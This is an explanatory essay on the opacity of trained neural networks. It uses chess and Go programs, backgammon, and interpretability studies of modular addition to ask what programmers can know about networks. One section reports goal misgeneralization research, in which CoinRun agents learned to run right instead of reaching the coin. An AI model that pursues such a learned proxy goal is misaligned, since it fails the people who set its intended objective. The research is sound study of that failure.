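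Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from an opaque model is usually link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, reports that others commonly echo this view. Sullivan's examples include two image-recognition networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors can learn from it because there is already good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. We can learn little from it about the origins of sexual orientation, because the evidence for a connection with facial features is poor.

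The rules of chess are exact, and anyone who doubts a move can play the position out. A grandmaster can analyse a surprising sacrifice from one of AlphaZero's games for a week and conclude that it works, without knowing anything about the network. This is a good reason to think that players can learn chess from an opaque program. However, the analysis doesn't make the network any less opaque.

### Deep Blue, Stockfish and the grandmaster

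The team behind Deep Blue knew its procedure but couldn't predict its moves. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes it as a machine that dedicated engineers built and programmed over ten years to do one thing. It could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, and none of its engineers could have played Kasparov on equal terms. But the search method takes perhaps a page to explain. The evaluation used 8,000 patterns, but each had a meaning and the way of combining them was simple. It's natural to say that Deep Blue's designers knew how it worked, and if they did, knowing how a system works can't require predicting its moves.

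With Stockfish, people wrote all of the code and still lost track of some of the reasons for it. James Somers reported in The New Yorker in 2018 that Stockfish's hand-written code had grown by trial and error and that it puzzled its own coders. Contributors propose a change, volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old version and the new one, and the change stays if the new version does better. A line that gives a bishop slightly more credit in some situation may be perfectly readable, and its author may have no idea why it wins games. (Since 2020, Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions, so this describes the older program.)

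Creel discusses the same problem in climate models. Programmers add kludges, local fixes that make a model run properly but have no basis in theory. After enough of them, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm its programmers had in mind. A program can therefore lack functional transparency even though people wrote it. Stockfish's coders still had one advantage over AlphaZero's engineers, because each line of the evaluation referred to something on the board, such as a bishop or a passed pawn, even when nobody could justify the number attached to it.

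A chess grandmaster plays well without being able to say how. Grandmasters give reasons for their moves, often good ones, but they rarely explain why a move came to mind before thirty others. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, makes the point that human minds are often opaque to one another, and sometimes to themselves. In a tweet quoted in KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly granted that people can't say how an AI arrives at its model, but added that he couldn't explain his own ability to catch a ball either.

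O'Reilly is right that a player can have a skill without being able to explain it. But that comparison is about what players know of their own play, and AlphaZero's engineers are more like a grandmaster's coach, who set the exercises and saw the results. A coach can know everything about the lessons but very little about what they changed in the pupil's brain. The engineers have a large advantage over a coach because they can read and change any weight or activation as often as they like.

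| | Deep Blue's team | Stockfish's coders before 2020 | A grandmaster, about their own play | AlphaZero's engineers, about the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people made it | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Every step | With a computer | With a computer | No | With a computer |
| Its moves, without running it | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| A compact procedure | Yes | For the search, less so for the evaluation | No | No |
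| Features it responds to | Yes | Yes | In part | Only through later experiments |
| How to change it as intended | Mostly | Largely by trial and error | Through practice | Mostly by retraining |

Deep Blue's team clearly knew more than AlphaZero's engineers in two rows of the table. They could state the procedure their program followed, and they knew its features because they had chosen them. When people say that nobody knows how a neural network works, they generally mean that something like this knowledge is missing.

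### A test for understanding a Go program

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, set his colleagues a challenge that combines several of these abilities: to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best publicly available program at the time was KataGo, which also uses a trained network inside a hand-written search. Filan suggested that someone who succeeded should be able to say, without running the program, how it will reply to strategies it hasn't met, such as mimic Go, in which a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying its numbers.

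The two parts are separate. Deep Blue's team could have written an equivalent program from scratch, since they had already done so once, but they could not have predicted how the machine would respond to every new plan. For the list of eight numbers in the counters game, anyone who has spotted the multiples of four passes both parts.

The ban on copying numbers prevents someone from moving the weights to another computer and calling the result a new program, but it doesn't prevent them from training a fresh network to imitate KataGo's moves. The new network's weights would differ from the original's, but nobody would understand either network. The test only works if the person writes the playing procedure rather than leaving it to more training.

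People who replied to Filan doubted that anyone could pass. Some of what the program has learned might be a sum of 20,000 small features of the board, with no pattern in the multipliers that could be used to shorten it. Others proposed an easier version, in which a person never holds all of the program's knowledge at once but has a tool that correctly explains any move or position on request. That would be enough for many purposes, such as finding out why KataGo had just lost a large group of stones. It would be less useful for anticipating surprises, because someone would have to think of the right question before the game.

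### The argument that programmers do not know

The case for saying that programmers do not know how a trained network works runs roughly as follows.

1. The programmers wrote only the training procedure.
2. The weights, which training set, determine how the network solves its problem.
3. Understanding a procedure does not give you understanding of what it produces.
4. Nothing else has yet given the programmers that understanding.

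Therefore, the programmers do not know how the network solves its problem.

The first premise is true of the network inside AlphaZero but not quite true of AlphaZero as a whole, because people also wrote its search. The second needs a small addition, since the weights do nothing without the architecture, which people chose. But AlphaZero's three networks played three different games while sharing nearly everything except their weights and the encoding of the games, so the weights clearly determine most of how each network plays.

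The third premise is false as a general law. An endgame table lists every chess position with a few pieces and records whether it is won, drawn or lost. A program fills in the table by working backwards from the checkmates, much as the search program in the counters game worked upwards from the empty pile. Anyone who understands this procedure knows what every entry means and why it is correct, without looking at any of them. MENACE is similar, because Michie decided what each bead count meant before the first game.

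So the argument needs a reason why training a network is different, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) offers one. It describes the training procedure as entirely transparent. Students in a first machine learning course often have to write their own code for backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate the slopes. The trained network is opaque because it has so many weights, its output does not change in proportion to its input, and a partly random process of correcting errors set the weights. AlphaZero's loss measures only how close the network's outputs are to the stored answers. It does not specify what any weight should stand for, whereas the procedure that fills an endgame table specifies what every entry stands for. This supports a more limited third premise, that understanding how a network was trained does not guarantee understanding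 the result. The premise leaves open how much the training procedure might still reveal.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what "understanding" means, and the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing throughout. If it means being able to trace the steps, the premise is false, because anyone with the weights and a computer can do that. If it means knowing some of the features the network responds to, the premise is false for any network in which researchers have found some. The premise is most plausible if understanding means having a compact procedure for everything the network does. No one has published such a procedure for AlphaZero. But the word "yet" limits the premise to the current state of research, so a new result could make it false without affecting the other three premises.

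### Who accepts which premise

An early version of the dispute took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and may be dangerous as a result. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program was one of the first programs to improve with experience, published a refutation under the same title. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

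In one sense Samuel was right, and he would be right about AlphaZero too, because its weights follow from the program, the rules of chess, the seed and the order in which the processors finished their work. But this only explains where the weights came from. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has in some sense put in every theorem, and still has to discover them. Samuel's program gave him less reason to worry than AlphaZero would have. It judged a position by adding up features of the board that he had chosen, and its learning mostly adjusted how much each feature counted. He could look at a number the program had learned and say which feature it multiplied. The third premise therefore largely failed for his program, because his procedure had fixed in advance what the learned numbers meant.

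AlphaGo's developers explained clearly in public how they made the program. Google's *AlphaGo*, a 2016 announcement, explains that it combines a tree search with two networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner, each with 12 layers and millions of connections. The team began by training them on 30 million moves from human games. To describe how AlphaGo played, however, DeepMind looked at its games, as a Go commentator would. The company wrote that Go style is "difficult to encapsulate" and called AlphaGo's strategy flexible and open-minded. This describes the strategy but does not explain how the networks produced the moves. None of this contradicts the four premises.

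Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, flatly denied the fourth premise. The firm told the US president in a 2023 briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances, which it didn't specify, had "resolved" the problem of AI models whose reasoning is not transparent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected the responses in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of networks, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work."

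Some of the people behind the statement also backed away from it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed it, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true. The firm was arguing for openly published models, and publishing a model's weights lets anybody trace its arithmetic. But the statement was about the logic behind a model's conclusions, which a trace doesn't reveal.

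Yudkowsky and Soares accept the argument's conclusion. They agree that, in a sense, the physics of the chips and the mathematics of the weights explain everything a model does, but they consider these the wrong level of description. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. In the terms used here, they grant that developers know how they made the model and can trace its steps, but deny that developers know its procedure.

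They take Deep Blue as their standard of real understanding. They write that its builders could have explained the entire meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. By that standard, they judge that research on the insides of networks has achieved less than a thousandth of what it would need, though they say they did not calculate the figure. The standard fits Deep Blue reasonably well, although the team could know what a number meant and still set it incorrectly, as happened with the values for the king's pawn shelter.

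For a network, though, it may be wrong to ask for the entire meaning of each number. One can often rescale the weights around a unit without changing any output, so a single weight has no meaning apart from its neighbours, even in a network whose procedure somebody has completely worked out. A description of the procedure avoids this problem and is a demanding enough standard.

Good research can still fall far short of finding the procedure a model follows, as an experiment that impressed Yudkowsky shows. In late 2024, language models often claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each unit of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, the summaries linked some of the most active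 units to the September 11 attacks, other dates, or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing those units made the model give the right answer. The researchers had identified features that the model was responding to and used them to correct its behaviour, but they still had no description of how it compares two decimals when it gets the answer right.

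## How much the training procedure reveals about the result

The training procedure can reveal a good deal about a network, though knowing the procedure may not be enough to understand the network. For example, an engineer can use AlphaZero's training procedure to work out several things about its network before looking at any of the weights.

### What follows from the procedure

The loss function determines what the forecast v means. Training penalises the square of the gap between v and the result, and the forecast with the smallest average squared gap is the average result. If self-play reached a position 100 times and the player to move won 50 of the games, drew 20 and lost 30, the best forecast is 0.2. So v estimates how AlphaZero would do on average from that position against itself. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so 0.2 can't be the result under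 perfect play. It also isn't a forecast of how AlphaZero would do against a human.

The architecture limits what the network can compute. Each convolutional layer computes its numbers for a square from that square and its neighbours, so information moves across the board one square per layer. No unit in the first three layers can depend on both a bishop on a1 and a rook on h8, because the two corners are seven squares apart. The network also performs the same number of steps for every position, so only the search around it can run longer on hard ones.

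The training data give some idea of where the network is likely to be reliable. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so training corrected the network often on positions that tend to come up in those games, and rarely or never on others. A MENACE box that no game reached still holds the beads Michie put in it. In AlphaZero's network, all positions share the same weights, so training changes the output even for positions that never came up, but the loss doesn't include those outputs.

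### Where training leaves the choice open

Training can leave a network's weights undecided. Suppose a network has two inputs, one that is 1 when a coin is close by and another that is 1 when the right-hand wall is close by. Its output is the first input times w₁ plus the second times w₂. In training the coin always lies beside the wall, so both inputs are always 1 at the same time, and the correct output is then 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

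Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step because the loss has the same slope for each, so the difference between the weights never changes. If one seed starts them at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If another starts them at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two runs have the same loss from start to finish, so an engineer could not tell them apart by watching the loss. But when the coin appears without the wall, the first network outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.2.

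Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity in a real game. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

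A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared an agent trained this way with a program that only moved or jumped to the right. The agent did only 3.63% better, and that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in another version of the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

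"Run right" is only a guess about what the agents had learned, since "go to the wall" would fit the same behaviour. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues put in an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. But the network's forecast of future reward was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The policy and the forecast shared most of their layers and came from the same training run, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who knew how the researchers had built the training levels could see that the coin and the right-hand end always went together, but could not have predicted from the training code that the policy would follow one cue and the forecast another.

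### Move 37 and a second training run

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators, and Lee took 15 minutes to reply. A blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), distinguishes two questions about the move: whether the same trained system would have played it again, and whether a newly trained AlphaGo would have played it at all.

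AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, gave the move a very low probability. Under the selection rule that AlphaZero used later, with k = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.03 after 1,000 tries of other moves and 0.1 after 10,000. That may be enough to get it tried, but the bonus falls with each visit, so the move ends up as the favourite only if its average result, Q, is high. In AlphaGo, Q came partly from a value network and partly from fast simulations of the rest of the game. The simulations used a fast policy trained on human positions, so the post attributes the high Q mainly to the value network, which had learned from self-play. The same network would give the same forecast if it were given the position again, although some choices during the search were random.

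A second training run would have involved many more random choices. AlphaGo's training drew human positions at random, picked earlier versions of the program at random as opponents, and sampled the moves in the games from which the value network learned. The post concludes that move 37 was not inevitable, because another run might never have explored moves like it. It bases this on DeepMind's description of the system, not on a second run. Random choices make a different result possible, but not necessarily likely. If the move was good, networks with different training histories might all have come to rate it highly.

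In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a much smaller system more than 1,000 times. They started from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who had trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained batches of agents that differed only in their seeds, which determined both the starting weights and the mazes each agent met.

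Most agents again chose the yellow gem over a red line. Results varied much more when the researchers removed the background pattern and offered a red line and a green line instead. Some agents consistently chose red, about as many chose green, and many had no strong preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the image format, which gives the network three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow shows up in the red and green grids but not in the blue one, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line from either the red grid or the green one. An engineer who knew the image format could have predicted both possibilities, but would have had to test each agent to find out which grid it had learned to use. The colour grids still left a lot unexplained, because agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in their choices between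 the gem and the red line.

### Knowing the rule without knowing why it works

A 1990s dispute about backgammon gives some reason to doubt that engineers understand the training itself. So far we have assumed that they do, and asked what this reveals about the network.

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM reported that a network had learned to play backgammon well by playing against itself. He used temporal-difference learning, which moves the forecast for each position towards the forecast for the next one, and the last forecast towards the actual result. A later version, TD-Gammon, also used features designed by experts and became one of the best players in the world. Researchers credited temporal-difference learning, but the method had not produced comparable breakthroughs in other games, and Pollack and Blair (1997), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, suspected that it wasn't the reason for the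 success.

They tested this by leaving it out. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 3,980 weights, all initially zero. It scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the highest score. They trained it by hill-climbing, which needs no gradient. The program added random noise to every weight, played the altered network against the original, and kept the altered one if it won more than half the games.

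The network improved quickly at first and then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed the dice, which could let a lucky novice replace a well-tested champion. So they had the two networks play games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides reversed. A winning challenger no longer replaced the champion but only shifted it slightly:

new champion = 0.95 · champion + 0.05 · challenger.

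At first, a challenger had to win three games out of four. This rose to five out of six after 10,000 rounds and seven out of eight after 70,000. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best players won about 45%.

Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon's success owed more to self-play and to backgammon than to the learning algorithm. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, but the program may settle into repeating the same few kinds of game, or learn to draw with itself, and stop improving. Backgammon makes this less likely because it has no draws, the dice lead to varied positions, and until late in the game a single roll can change who is winning. Pollack and Blair thought that chess and other games without chance were especially prone to the problem.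 AlphaZero later learned chess by self-play, but it also used search, and its designers deliberately varied its training games.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by playing each of his 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games.

| Training method | Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, original experiment | 20 | 40%, at best about 45% |
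| Hill-climbing, Tesauro's replication | 20 | 41% at best |
| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

For networks with 20 hidden units, Tesauro estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When his replication stopped improving, its weights were still very small. The output of these hidden units is almost linear near zero, so a network with tiny weights does little more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs. It can't easily learn, for instance, that a piece on one point is strong only if another point is also occupied. Tesauro suspected that the gap arose because hill-climbing had produced only this simpler sort of judgement, while temporal-difference learning had produced a richer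 one.

Tesauro's figures show that the learning algorithm made a large difference to the strength of the networks, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that self-play at backgammon can take even a crude learning algorithm surprisingly far. He called hill-climbing's success surprising, and objected only to strong conclusions about why TD-Gammon had worked. Both sides knew every line of the procedures, but they disagreed about which part was responsible for the success and had to settle what they could by experiment.

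Stein and Raidl see difficulties like this as a general feature of neural networks. They attribute learning opacity to three properties that make the training of a network resemble the weather or an ecosystem. Lack of access isn't the cause, they argue, because researchers can record every weight at every step. Their argument needs some adjustment for game-playing programs, since they discuss networks that learn from labelled examples.

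Training is sensitive to how people choose the starting weights. Some networks use units whose output curve flattens at both ends. One common curve, the hyperbolic tangent, has a slope of 1 when the unit's input is 0 but only about 0.01 when the input is 3. The training procedure multiplies by this slope when it calculates how much to change the unit's weights, so if the starting weights give many units large inputs, those units' weights hardly change and training stalls. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which different ranges for the random starting weights changed the error rate on new images by up to 12%. In another case, training succeeded with one setting and failed with another. These results concern the method for drawing the starting weights and don't show that every new seed has a large effect.

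The second property is feedback. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, and changing that weight changes their slopes in the next step. For a network of realistic size, researchers have no practical formula for the weights after 700,000 steps, so they must run the training and study the results statistically. Self-play adds another feedback loop that Stein and Raidl's examples lack, because the weights also determine which games the network learns from next.

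Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In one experiment, researchers first showed a network squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then more varied shapes. How well it classified new images depended on when they made the switch. In another, a change too small to see in a single training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. That was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

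Stein and Raidl argue that the starting weights and the data limit what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of a result without calculating it. They add that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a learning process without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. Engineers know the update rule and can say exactly what it does at each step, but they often don't know why it succeeds or which solution it will find.

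In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) admit that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error, but they're much more hopeful. They say the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", which physicists have dealt with before. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory of training that similarly predicts overall quantities, such as how a network's error falls as its size and data grow, and they cite simple laws of this kind that researchers have already found. This may appeal to people who would rather study learning rules than trained networks, such as the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording. It is also compatible with most of what Stein and Raidl say, because a theory could predict a network's error well without showing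 whether the network is following the coin or the wall.

### When separate runs agree

However, training runs with different seeds often produce similar results. AlphaZero's runs all reached similar strength, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents with different seeds, and researchers have repeated findings about Sokoban-playing networks on networks trained from other seeds. Simon and colleagues say that even quite different networks often end up with similar internal representations, and they count this as evidence for their theory. If nearly every run turns out the same way, an engineer who knows the procedure and has seen a few results can predict the next one fairly well.

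This knowledge comes from observing a sample of results, though, and a sample can miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several that behaved unlike all the rest. One of these was the only agent that navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that the developers of the largest AI models can't repeat the training even 100 times.

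What the runs agree on also matters. Networks that play equally well may respond to different features, and networks that give the same answers may calculate them differently, as with the two algorithms for clock-face addition.

### Predicting which solution training will select

Some recent work tries to predict the solution before anyone looks inside the network. It usually starts from the observation that training tends to favour simple solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation by giving each possible solution a cost:

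cost = L + N · d.

One theory is that a network will behave like the solution that needs the fewest bits in total, L + Nd. L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the solution predicts imperfectly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a better solution takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut needs 400 bits in total and the better solution needs 1,100. The totals are equal at 4,500 examples, and beyond that the better solution needs fewer bits. More data do not always help, because an even more complex solution may predict the training data better by relying on some accident of how people collected them.

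Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and those above it. Besides the digit's shape, the images contained two other clues that were useful in training but could mislead later. The digit's colour was an easy clue. A pattern of dots at the edge was a better one, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use it. With more training data, networks moved between the clues in the same order as the theory's ideal learner.

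The formula also suggests a reason for the CoinRun results, although Marty and colleagues tested it on labelled images, not agents. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "run right" and "get the coin" fit the training levels equally well, so d is the same for both. The simpler one is then favoured however many levels there are, so 100,000 are no better than 1,000. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels, "run right" incurs a penalty that grows with N, and enough training should favour "get the coin".

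*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes more detailed predictions for small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In one task, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. The training data come from a fixed set of urns. The network can memorise those urns and work out which one the balls probably came from, or it can use a general rule that works for any urn.

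Suppose the training set has just two urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red, and the network has seen three reds and one blue. Under the memorising strategy, the first urn is about eleven times as likely as the second, and the chance of another red is 0.84. The general rule adds one to the count of each colour and gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. A researcher can therefore tell which strategy the network is using from its predictions.

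Wurgaft and colleagues found that training on more urns moved networks from memorising towards the general rule. With a moderate number of urns, networks learned the general rule first, then switched to memorising with further training. The researchers' model trades off how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is. It predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using their weights, including under conditions the researchers had not used to fit it. However, the model has three adjustable numbers, which they set by looking at trained networks, so the prediction doesn't come from the training procedure alone. The model also predicts only the networks' outputs, not the steps that produce them.

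*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) is a more recent study of a related task, in which the next item depends on the one before. It describes four strategies, because a network can memorise or generalise, and in either case can use how often each item occurs or which items follow which. During training the network passed through separate strategies, and its loss levelled off close to the values calculated for some of them. An engineer who had those values could get some idea of the current strategy from the loss alone.

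Near the point where networks switch from one strategy to another, even a good theory may predict only the probability of each. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, derived how varied the training tasks must be before a small transformer generalises. Close to that threshold, the networks fell into two groups, and the theory explains why.

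In all these experiments, the researchers began with a short list of possible solutions. They had built the colour, the digit's shape and the dots into the images, and the strategies for the urns came from mathematics. For a chess network, someone would first have to work out what the possible solutions are and how complex each one is for the network's architecture and learning algorithm.

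## Learned algorithms read from the weights: modular addition and Sokoban

Researchers can also study a trained network's weights and activations to work out what it has learned. This has worked best with small networks. In two cases, researchers recovered much of a procedure that nobody had written. One network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, and the other plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

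### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, the numbers a and b run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition with p = 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers used 30% for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4 or that the numbers form a circle. The main network had one attention layer, which combines information from the two numbers, followed by one ordinary layer of 512 units. It scored each of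 the 113 possible answers and gave the one with the highest score.

The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network and concluded that it used the following procedure.

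The network first turns each number a into the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle as its cosine and sine. This places the numbers around a circle. With k = 1 they go round once in their usual order, and with k = 2 they go round twice.

The network then adds the two angles, A and B, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

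sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B.

Finally, it compares the total with the angle of each possible answer c and gives c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which are exactly the cosine and sine for 2. The scores are:

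| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, leaving very little room for error. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. An answer that is wrong by 50 scores 0.998 at frequency 52, but 0.34, −1.00, 0.63 and −0.86 at the other four. If all five count equally, its total is 0.11, while the right answer gets 5.

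### Checking the procedure

Nanda and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence that the network does this, because a person looking through thousands of numbers can find patterns that have nothing to do with what the network computes.

They began with the weights that turn each number into activations. These weights rose and fell in regular waves as the number increased, and only six frequencies contributed significantly. The later parts of the network used five of the six. An unstructured table of memorised answers would have been unlikely to produce this pattern.

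The researchers then checked whether the network computed the quantities that the procedure needs. The combinations of units that the output weights read matched the cosine and sine of the summed angle, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. The score formula, added up over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

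The most convincing evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 units with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten signals that carry the cosine and sine of the sum at each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

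Knowing the procedure also helped Nanda and colleagues understand the training. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then without them. Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure, although its results on the test pairs barely changed. It then lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the procedure, and the test results suddenly improved. The researchers attribute this to the penalty on large weights, since the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. They could explain the timing of the jump afterwards but had no general way to predict it.

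### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained on the same task with p = 59. One had normal attention, and its behaviour matched the procedure above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to always give the two numbers equal weight. That network also placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but it used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

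The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4, though closer to the centre. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line, or thin slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. If it doubles the midpoint's angle, both directions along the line give the same answer, because twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 on a clock.

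This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In general, the score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite each other. With p = 7 and k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, with the nearest rivals at 0.62. The Pizza gives the right answer 0.90 for 5 + 4, with the nearest rivals at 0.56, but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, with the nearest rivals at 0.14. Both procedures pick the right answer for both sums, but the Pizza does so by a much smaller margin for 6 + 3.

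Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

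Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza seems to depend largely on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention switched on to different degrees. Networks above a fairly sharp threshold of attention mostly learned the Clock, and those below it mostly learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may have combined the two procedures, using different ones for different circles.

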